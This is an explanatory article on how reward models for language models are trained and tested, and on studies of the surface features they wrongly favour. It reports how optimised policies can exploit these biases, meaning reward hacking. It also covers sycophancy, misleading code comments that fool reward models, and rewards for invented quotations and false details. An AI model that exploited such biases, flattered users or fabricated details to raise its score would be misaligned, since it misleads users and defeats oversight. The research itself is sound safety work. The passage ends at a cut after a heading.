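# Surface-feature biases in reward models and how optimised policies exploit what benchmarks do not test

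## What is a reward model, and how is it used and tested?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers of large language models use these estimates because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or good advice, and asking a person to judge every response during training would cost too much. The estimates serve as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as recent machine learning.

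Many reward models score responses higher for length, tidy layout or a confident tone, whether or not these improve the response, and a language model trained on the scores learns to produce these features. How this happens, and why a test can miss it, depends on where the scores come from and how developers use them.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of one prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. In *Lecture 2* of a course based on the book, Lambert gives two answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". Developers use comparisons like this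 partly because people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than an expert can write an ideal one. But the label doesn't record the reason for the choice. The preferred answer about the sky is more informative, more formal, and more technical in its vocabulary, and any of these differences could explain the label.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Neural networks output numbers of either sign, so one writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score. The formula then becomes

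P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that annotators would choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

The network is normally a language model with one added layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. For each pair, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. If the annotator chose B, the update raises B's score relative to A's.

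The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 73%. The added constant can even differ between prompts, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, so a 5 for an answer about cooking and a 3 for an answer about tax law do not show that the cooking answer is better. Researchers must choose a zero point before comparing reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each model's scores so that responses from the untrained starting model averaged zero.

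The Bradley–Terry model is a useful approximation. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course points out that it ignores how people's preferences drift while they label and depend on framing and context, and that it reduces several dimensions of preference to one number. This last simplification matters most here because, when accuracy, tone and layout share a single scale, a gain in one can offset a loss in another.

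Some developers skip this training and prompt a general-purpose language model to grade or compare responses. Such a grader is an LLM judge.

### Selecting responses and training on them

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user sees the second. Selection does not change the policy's weights, although a developer can then fine-tune the policy on the winning responses. Because best-of-n depends only on which score is highest, the size of the winner's lead has no effect.

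Selection still changes what users see, and researchers usually measure the change with the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the old policy's, averaged over the responses that the new policy writes. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for n = 16 and only about 10 for n = 60,000, so even very heavy selection stays fairly close to the original policy by this measure.

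Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is a response, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the same model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it: it keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from losing its variety and settling on a single high-scoring answer.

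This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. A large β makes the factors nearly equal, so the policy hardly moves, while a small β turns modest differences in score into enormous differences in probability. If response A scores one point higher than response B, as in the earlier example, and the reference policy writes them equally often, the optimal policy writes A 2.7 times as often as B at β = 1, 7.4 times as often at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop short of it.

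The size of the gap between two responses' scores matters in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-n. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies.

Three algorithms recur in the research on reward-model bias:

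- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, takes several training steps on each fresh batch of samples and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, for instance 20%, in one round.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network that PPO needs for estimating expected reward, and instead compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.
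- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula for the optimum so that the policy's own probabilities play the part of the score, and then trains the policy directly on preference pairs with no separate reward model.

Some training runs use neither a learned reward nor a KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, omits the penalty and takes its reward from a rule-based verifier, which is possible because each question has a known answer. Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers still rely on a learned score or an LLM judge for them.

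### Testing the score

Reward models are usually tested on ranking accuracy. The tester takes a fixed set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and measures how often the model gives the better response the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench work this way, and the test takes little compute because it doesn't require training a policy.

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the reward gap. A pair counts as correct whether the preferred response scores higher by 0.01 or by 10, but these gaps have very different effects on the optimal policy, which depends exponentially on reward. Ranking accuracy also tests only the differences present in the pairs. If both responses in every pair have the same layout, the result doesn't show how the reward model scores layout.

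The second limit comes from the difference between two distributions, which Lamparth and colleagues make precise. The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses used to test the reward model. The policy-induced distribution consists of the responses that a policy writes after optimisation against that reward model. Training acts through the policy-induced distribution, which drifts away from the audit distribution because optimisation changes what the policy writes.

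Optimisation can make a feature common even when it is too rare to appear in a test set. Suppose the reference policy ends one response in 10,000 with a particular phrase, and the reward model gives every response the same score, plus one point if it ends with that phrase. A test set of 2,000 responses from the reference policy would most likely contain no example, yet at β = 0.1 the optimal policy ends about 69% of its responses with the phrase. Most benchmarks resemble the optimal policy's responses even less, because they do not draw their responses from the reference policy.

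*DeepSeekMath* addresses this drift by updating the reward model during reinforcement learning, since the old one may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. It trains the reward model further on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data, then continues training the policy with the updated model.

Reward models are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's score may track human judgement well on ordinary responses but stop tracking it once a policy has been trained to raise the score.

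The extreme case is overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* how this differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy earns higher scores from the reward model on new prompts too, and the problem is what the score measures.

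### Surface features and biases

A surface feature is a part of a response's wording or appearance that can change without affecting how correct or useful the response is. Examples include word count, bullet points, bold type and a stock closing phrase. A bias is a reward model's consistent preference for a feature that does not make the response better.

That last condition is needed because such features often make a response better. Lambert compares models before and after preference tuning and finds that the tuned ones keep the same facts but put the definition first and add headers and numbered lists, which makes the answers easier to use. A longer answer may contain the step that a beginner was missing. If the longer responses in a sample are better, a reward model that scores them higher is scoring correctly, so a correlation between score and length does not by itself establish a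 bias. The tester has to hold quality fixed and vary the feature. The natural way to do this is with a counterfactual pair, two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature under test.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built a test of length bias on this idea in *One Bias After Another*. They used grade-school mathematics questions, where an answer can be made longer and still be correct. For each question they prepared a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wordier version of it (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. The researchers require only that length makes no difference to the reward when correctness is fixed.

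Including an incorrect answer makes this design stronger than comparing only the two correct versions. A reader may reasonably prefer the 171-word version to the 477-word one, so a reward model that scores the shorter version higher is not obviously wrong. It is much harder to defend a reward model that scores an incorrect answer above a correct one because the correct one is long.

A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" is a small nuisance before a correct answer but a useful warning before a wrong one. Fein and colleagues therefore hold that a reward model capable of the task should rank the direct correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged incorrect answer and the direct incorrect answer. By this standard, a preference for directness is a bias only when the answer is wrong.

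## Which surface features are reward models known to prefer?

Researchers have tested reward models for a preference for length, list layout, jargon, vagueness, agreement with the user, confident wording, the position of an answer in a list, and the style of particular language models. They found some sensitivity to all of these, but the size of the effect varies widely, and people share some of the preferences. Some reward models prefer longer answers, while others prefer shorter ones.

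### Isolating one feature by rewriting

The simplest test compares the average scores of responses with and without a feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why this can mislead. Suppose the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will score the positive reviews higher on average, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it rewards positive sentiment.

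Counterfactual pairs, in which two responses differ in only one feature, avoid this problem. The practical way to make them in bulk is to have a language model rewrite each response and change only that feature, but language models follow this instruction imperfectly. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos too, whichever feature it was told to change. Comparing a reward model's scores for the original and the rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of the feature and the typo corrections.

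Their remedy is to rewrite twice. The tester has a positive review rewritten as negative, has the negative version rewritten as positive again, and compares the two rewrites with each other, leaving the original out. If y is the original, y₀ the rewrite without the feature and y₀₁ the second rewrite with the feature restored, the estimated effect is

r(y₀₁) − r(y₀), in place of r(y) − r(y₀).

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for positive sentiment and 0.5 for clean spelling, and the original text is positive but has typos. Rewriting it to be negative also fixes the typos, so comparing the original with this rewrite gives an estimated sentiment effect of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the true effect. If the rewrite is then rewritten to be positive again, both rewrites have clean spelling, and comparing them gives the true effect, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

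The average of these differences over many responses is correct if the rewriter's side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect without changing it. A rewriter breaks the first condition if it adds bullet points when making a text more formal but not when making one less formal.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the double rewrite to five features, with 100 questions for each. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Those for vagueness were about language-processing research, because vagueness is clearly a defect in an answer to a scientific question. In one example, about the health benefits of exercise, the plain answer mentions blood pressure and body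 weight, while the jargon version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

They scored both versions of each answer with four reward models, all trained on one preference dataset from the developer Skywork, and asked three people to choose between the same two versions. They then computed how often the reward models favoured the altered version, and how often their choices differed from the human majority's. The first rate has no fixed correct value, because if people prefer the altered version 70% of the time, a good reward model should too.

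The reward models scored the longer response higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models chose the response with jargon in slightly less than half of pairs (47.5%), which is a bias only in comparison with people, who chose it in 20.9%. The models chose the vague response in about 61% of pairs, also far more often than people did. The models' strongest preference was for lists, at 89.5%, but people chose lists about equally often, so this preference was not a bias in this test, at least for readers like these annotators.

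On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, with rates above 50% for jargon and vagueness and about 15% for lists. Chance alone would produce much of this disagreement. Two judges who chose independently, one picking jargon 47.5% of the time and the other 20.9%, would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon gave almost no help in predicting which response people would prefer in a given pair. For lists, two judges who each independently picked the list 89.5% of the time would disagree on about 19% of pairs, only about four percentage points more than the reward models and the human majority did.

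The human votes are also noisy. The published agreement score for length, 71.9%, implies that all three annotators chose the same response in only about one pair in six. This noise makes disagreement on individual pairs hard to interpret, but it affects the overall rates less. Random voting pulls the human rate towards 50%, so the true gap is probably, if anything, wider than the measured gap between 60.1% and 33.7%.

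The reward models' apparent preference for vagueness may partly be a preference for layout. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague response is a series of labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose, and these models choose lists nine times out of ten. The second rewrite would not cancel this effect, because the labelled points appear only when the rewriter makes the text vaguer.

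### Confident wording

Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models score hedged answers. One is an older model that the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Of the four newer models, one is from the Allen Institute for AI and three are from Skywork's second series, including the model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer appeared once as a plain statement and once after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

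When the correct answer included the hedge and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The paper prints this as a percentage, but its figures for individual models show that it means percentage points. The drops ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Based on the published results for each question set, average accuracy was about 44% with the hedge, which implies about 66% without it, so the hedge reduced the number of correct rankings by about a third.

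Hedging a wrong answer mostly lowered its score, when it should have raised it. Skywork's Llama-based model scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain wrong answer on only 0.7% of the mathematics questions, and on no more than 10% of the questions in any other set. But on one set of general-knowledge questions, the Allen Institute model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

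The researchers also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and noted which one earned the highest score. They then checked whether high confidence scored highest mainly on questions where the reward model ranked the correct answer first. The highest correlation was 0.35, and it was 0.18 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model and zero for DeBERTa. The reward for sounding sure therefore depends only weakly on whether the reward model can identify the right answer. All the hedging tests used one stock phrase, so a more useful expression of doubt, such as naming the step that might be wrong, could score differently.

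### Agreement with the user

Results on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, depend on what the model is agreeing with. Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that contain an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and rewrote the answers to be more agreeable. The four small reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. Three much larger general-purpose models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

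Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer answers that agree with a user's factual mistake. They took questions on which a reward model already scored the correct answer highest, and added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong one. The model should never then prefer the user's answer, but the best model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based one, did so on 23.7% of questions. The Allen Institute model did so on 58.3% and DeBERTa on 63.3%.

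DeBERTa's figure probably overstates its sycophancy. On questions it had answered correctly unaided, DeBERTa chose the correct answer only 60.2% of the time when the user suggested it, so almost any extra sentence seems to change its ranking. The Allen Institute model more clearly favours the user's suggestion, since it chose the correct answer 99.6% of the time under the same condition.

Written principles do not reliably prevent these preferences. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that combines rubric scores. The model was fitted to preferences that the language model Gemma produced when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight.

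### Option order and the style of particular models

A reward model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions can depend on the order of the options, although it should not. Fein and colleagues tested this by moving the correct option through positions A to D. On mathematics, DeBERTa's accuracy varied across the four positions with a standard deviation of 27.7 points. The leading Skywork model's accuracy varied by 7.6 points on mathematics but only 0.8 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When the options were written in an ordinary sentence, DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct one came last, while the four newer models were more accurate if it came first. For the leading Skywork model, the difference was 24.3 points on mathematics and zero on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Order seems to matter most on questions that are hard for the reward model.

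The evidence on style is weaker. The researchers tested whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's output. For each of ten language models, they computed the per-byte probability that the model assigned to a response, then subtracted the median of the same quantity for the other nine. A high value means the response is much more typical of that model than of most of the others. They then correlated this value with the reward across 4,800 responses to real users' prompts.

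The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Text typical of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored lower with the leading Skywork model (−0.21) and higher with DeBERTa (0.16). This test does not hold quality fixed, so the shared preference for Qwen-like text may partly reflect better answers. Quality is a weaker explanation for the two reward models' opposite responses to Llama 2's style.

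### Rewrites that should leave the ranking alone

A different kind of test alters both responses in a pair and checks whether the model still prefers the better one. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such rewrites to the pairs in RewardBench. They tested ten of RewardBench's top-ranked models from December 2024, including seven that output a score and three language models that pick the better of two responses. The table shows results for one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Its accuracy before rewriting differs between rows because each rewrite applies to a different part of the benchmark.

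| Rewrite | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 92% | 91% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91% | 75% |
| Minified code (short variable names, no spare whitespace) | 93% | 91% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "# bad" on the correct program, "# good" on the wrong one | 93% | 22% |
| The other program pasted in where it never runs | 93% | 15% |
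| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% | 73% |

Minifying code or adding comments does not change what a program does, but either can change how accurately reward models judge it. When code was minified, one of the ten models gained 3 points and most lost fewer than 10, but Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model lost 18. Misleading comments lowered accuracy far more. With "# bad" on the correct program and "# good" on the wrong one, the ten models' accuracy fell to between 10% and 63%. The Skywork model in the table still scored 93% when both programs had the same comment, so it is misled by the content of comments rather than their presence.

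In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model can therefore rank these pairs correctly by format alone. Swapping the formats lowered the Skywork model's accuracy by 22 points, which suggests that some of its original accuracy came from this shortcut. InternLM2-20B, another of the ten models, went from 94% to 95%, so not every model depends on the shortcut.

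Most of these rewrites treat both responses alike, so they measure how fragile a ranking is rather than which feature a reward model favours. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and only small manual checks confirmed that they kept the original meaning, so the results for paraphrases are somewhat uncertain. Even so, accuracy fell unevenly enough to reorder the models, and the score-producing model that originally ranked first lost that place under 18 of the 28 rewrites. Wu and colleagues designed the rewrites by hand, without reference to any particular reward model, and expect that an automated search for damaging rewrites would lower accuracy further.

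Scores often changed substantially even where the ranking held, and such changes can still affect reinforcement learning.

### When the preference for length reverses

Of these preferences, the one for length has been documented the longest. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence of it from the first uses of RLHF on language models up to 2026. The evidence is more mixed in a grade-school mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, which pairs an incorrect answer first with a concise correct answer and then with a wordy correct answer. The first two columns of figures below show how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher. The last column shows the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, which covers a much wider range of prompts.

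| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Wordy correct answer wins | Score–length correlation, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |

DeBERTa has the well-known bias towards longer answers. It cannot distinguish correct from wrong answers when the two are similar in length, but it scores the correct answer higher 84% of the time when that answer is more than twice as long as the wrong one. The four newer models are biased towards shorter answers. The Allen Institute model ranks a short wrong answer above a correct one in 19% of cases when the correct answer is concise, and in 44% when it is wordy.

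Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to data curation, since the developers of the newer models selected their training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. This is plausible but untested, because DeBERTa is also older, smaller and built on a different kind of language model, and the comparison does not include the same reward model trained with and without the curation.

Part of the effect may come from how the wordy answers were made. A language model rewrote each solution once, with an instruction to make it at least two to three times longer, so any other change it introduced, such as repetition or a muddled step, is counted as an effect of length. When the researchers instead sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question from one small model, the four newer reward models' scores had almost no correlation with length (−0.02 to 0.03). These reward models may therefore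 be penalising padding rather than length in general.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives some independent support for a reversal of the length preference. On mathematical reasoning, the standard reward models it tested gave markedly lower scores to longer responses. But this correlation is across different problems, and the longer responses may have scored lower because their problems were harder.

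Outside mathematics, reward models still prefer longer answers. On RewardBench 2, length and reward are positively correlated for all five models, although the longer answers there may also be better. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested chat directly in *BiasReducer*, using 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which a person had chosen the shorter response and that response had no more formatting than the other. Five reward models agreed with the person between 20% and 51% of the time. Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-based model, which belongs to the same series as the models that penalise wordy mathematics, agreed on 22.9%. These pairs overstate the problem to some extent, because the researchers selected them for the conflict, and a longer response that one person rejected might still please most readers. Even so, a model that penalised length in general would not choose the longer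 response in more than three-quarters of these pairs.

A reward model can thus favour brevity on one kind of prompt and length on another, so a single correction for length would help on some prompts and do harm on others. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which two methods of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. A penalty on long responses would worsen the Allen Institute model's errors on wordy mathematics.

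## How are unexpected preferences found, such as stock phrases and bare code?

The tests described so far each began with a suspected feature, such as length or hedging, so they could not reveal a preference that nobody had thought of. A developer could train a policy against the reward model and see which habits emerge, but that is expensive and reveals the problem late. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for unsuspected preferences using only the reward model's scores. It uses language models to guess what the reward model favours, then tests each guess with counterfactual pairs.

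### Searching for a bias that has no name yet

The method works with attributes, which are features of a response described in ordinary words, such as "triple spaces between words". To test an attribute A, a language model rewrites responses into counterfactual pairs, with and without A. The bias strength R(A) is the average difference in reward:

R(A) = average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀),

where x is a prompt, y₁ is the version with the attribute and y₀ is the version without it. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also picks the better version in each pair. J(A) is the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the attribute, with a tie counting as half. The attribute counts as a bias if

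R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

The attribute raises the reward on average, but the judge more often prefers the response without it. R(A) is an average of reward differences, so a few large ones can make it positive even if the reward model scores the response without the attribute higher in most pairs.

The researchers ran the search separately on 20 topics, including Python debugging, opinions about politicians and drafting a work email, because a reward model may favour a feature on one kind of prompt only. A language model wrote the prompts for each topic. The search then goes as follows:

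1. Six open language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and suggests features that set the high-scoring answers apart. Its instructions don't mention reward-model bias, because it might then repeat the biases it had read about in training. The researchers also reverse the scores, so that it thinks it is describing bad answers and leans towards undesirable features. Merging similar suggestions leaves 64 candidates.
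3. GPT-5 mini rewrites answers to add each attribute, and the researchers estimate R(A) and J(A) on a small batch of prompts.
4. The 16 candidates with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A) survive.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the testing and selection repeat. After five rounds the search has tested 320 attributes and kept 10.
6. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast join GPT-5 mini as rewriters for a stricter test on new prompts. The researchers then remove duplicates by hand, along with any attribute that people would not find undesirable.

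Repeated variation can produce attributes very different from the first guess. One sampled answer about politics contained a typo, which prompted the candidate "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". This lowered the reward (R = −0.40), and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it further (−0.76). But the variation after that, extra spacing between words, raised it (+0.91) and led to triple spaces. The search could keep the first two because it also selects for attributes that the judge rates very poorly. If it had kept only attributes that raised the reward, it would have dropped the typo candidate at the start.

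Wang and colleagues compared the five-round search with a three-round search and with a single wide round, each testing 320 attributes. The five-round search found the most biases and the strongest ones, but the researchers ran each version only once.

### What the search found in one leading model

The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the RewardBench 2 leader that Fein and colleagues also tested. Seventeen candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, reached a final test on unseen prompts. Ten had statistically significant effects for both the reward model and the judge. To pass, an effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. The table shows eight of the seventeen, with the range across rewriters.

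| Attribute added | Topic | Change in reward | Judge's win rate | Passed both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Opening that begins "As an AI" and promises objective analysis | Political opinions | +1.16 to +1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 | Yes |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 | Yes |
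| Claim to "continuously learn" | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy beliefs | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" as the last words | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 0.50 | No, the judge was neutral |
| "Notes:" section in each docstring | Python debugging | +0.26 to +0.77 | 0.35 to 0.50 | No, neither result was significant |
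| Long bullets in place of short ones | TikTok ideas | +0.27 to +6.37 | 0.18 to 0.33 | No, the reward result was not significant |

"Hope this helps!" fails the requirement that J(A) < 0.5 because the judge does not penalise it. But the reward model favours the phrase very consistently even though it adds no information, so it is a bias in the broader sense of a preference for something that doesn't improve a response. The phrase adds about 0.9 points to the score of a Python answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, adding that much to one of two equally scored answers raises its predicted share of annotators' choices from 50% to about 71%. The requirement therefore excludes useless but harmless phrases, which are a plausible source of verbal tics in a trained policy.

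The "As an AI" opening passes, although the judge disfavours it only mildly. The "Notes:" section, which lists assumptions and edge cases in a function's built-in description, is the weakest candidate of the three stock wordings. Such notes can also help programmers, so even a clear preference for them would be harder to call a bias.

Most worryingly, the search found that uncited quotations raised the reward on one topic, which consisted of questions about plausible events that never happened. In one example, the original answer said only that it could not provide information about specific newspaper articles. The rewriter added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief called Jane Doe.

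Wang and colleagues suspected that this was part of a wider pattern, so they wrote a new attribute by hand: specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. They told the rewriters to keep the length and tone, and not to turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal. The invented details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, a gap that corresponds to a predicted 93% of annotators choosing the invented version. The judge chose it 15.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues speculate that rewards like this may be one reason RLHF makes language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

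### Preferences that change with the topic

After finding the triple-space bias in political questions, the researchers measured it on all 20 topics. Triple spaces raised the reward on 13 topics and lowered it on 7. The largest increases were on conspiracy beliefs (2.37 points) and questions about the model's consciousness (2.31). The reward fell by 2.20 points on Python debugging, 2.34 on explanations of scientific concepts, and 3.68 on work emails.

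Triple spaces raised or lowered the reward by more than a point on most of the 20 topics, but the unweighted average effect is only about +0.07, so a test that pooled the topics would have found almost no preference. The topics with positive effects are mostly conversational, and those with negative effects are mostly requests for a finished product or a factual explanation, but nobody has established why the sign changes.

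The preference for lists also depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of existing datasets, and only bold type raised the reward. On 64 requests for how-to guides, the same model also strongly favoured lists. A list suits a sequence of steps, so this preference may well be correct. Differences in prompts also help to explain why results on lists vary between tests. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that older Skywork-trained models chose lists in nine pairs out of ten, but they used different prompts as well as different models.

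### What the search can miss or misread

The search can find only preferences on which the reward model and the judge disagree. If both favour the same bad habit, J(A) exceeds 0.5 and the search discards the attribute. This is a real possibility for sycophancy, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that large language models used as judges chose agreeable answers far more often than people did. The search did find one sycophantic attribute with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The reward model gave higher scores to answers telling conspiracy believers that their vigilance was responsible scepticism, while the judge disfavoured them. Wang and colleagues expect any capable and well-aligned judge to give similar results, but they did not repeat the search with a second judge.

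A judge can also penalise a suggestion that many users would accept. The suggestion to see a mental health professional won only 17–26% of comparisons, perhaps because it treats a mistaken belief as an illness. It could be good advice for someone who really is distressed.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) relies on human preferences instead of the judge's opinion, although GPT-5.5 still filters the final list of potential biases. It samples 50 preference pairs for each reward model and proposes explanations for the model's choices. It keeps an explanation as a potential bias only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice and counterfactual edits in both directions confirm that the feature affects the score. But people may have rejected a response for reasons unrelated to the feature, and 50 pairs are too few to contain many rare phrases.

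Rewriting is another source of error. To save money, Wang and colleagues usually used the original response as the version without the attribute, so only the other version had been rewritten. A difference in reward could therefore come from other changes made during rewriting, a problem that Reber and colleagues designed their double rewrite to solve. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters not to correct mistakes and used three of them, which guards against the habits of any one rewriter but not against habits all three share.

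The results vary with the rewriter. GPT-5 mini produced the largest increase in reward for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about 6 expected by chance. It was the only rewriter used during the search, so the search probably selected attributes that worked well with its way of adding them. In the most extreme case, long bullets for TikTok ideas raised the reward by 6.37 with GPT-5 mini and by 0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The final test correctly rejected that candidate.

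Some of the ten confirmed biases may partly reflect length. Wang and colleagues give three example pairs each for the uncited quotation, the mental health suggestion, and a description of the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. In eight of these nine pairs, the original is a refusal of one or two sentences, and most of the rewrites add a sentence to it. The reward model may give a higher score to any addition to a bare refusal, regardless of content. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test this. The objection does not apply to triple spaces, which add no words.

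The choice of topics also limits the search. The researchers wrote all 20 topics, used synthetic prompts and tested one family of reward models. To estimate how much the first step misses, they added artificial biases to a reward model's scores, for instance in favour of answers that open with "Sure". The language model often proposed the right feature even when random noise was much larger than the bias. It did worst when almost none or almost all of the sampled answers had the feature. The search therefore relies on the later variations to find rare features. It found triple spaces this way, although none of the sampled answers contained them.

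Wang and colleagues note that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because the text that would earn the reward is so different from what the reference policy writes.

### Starting from the answers instead of the scores

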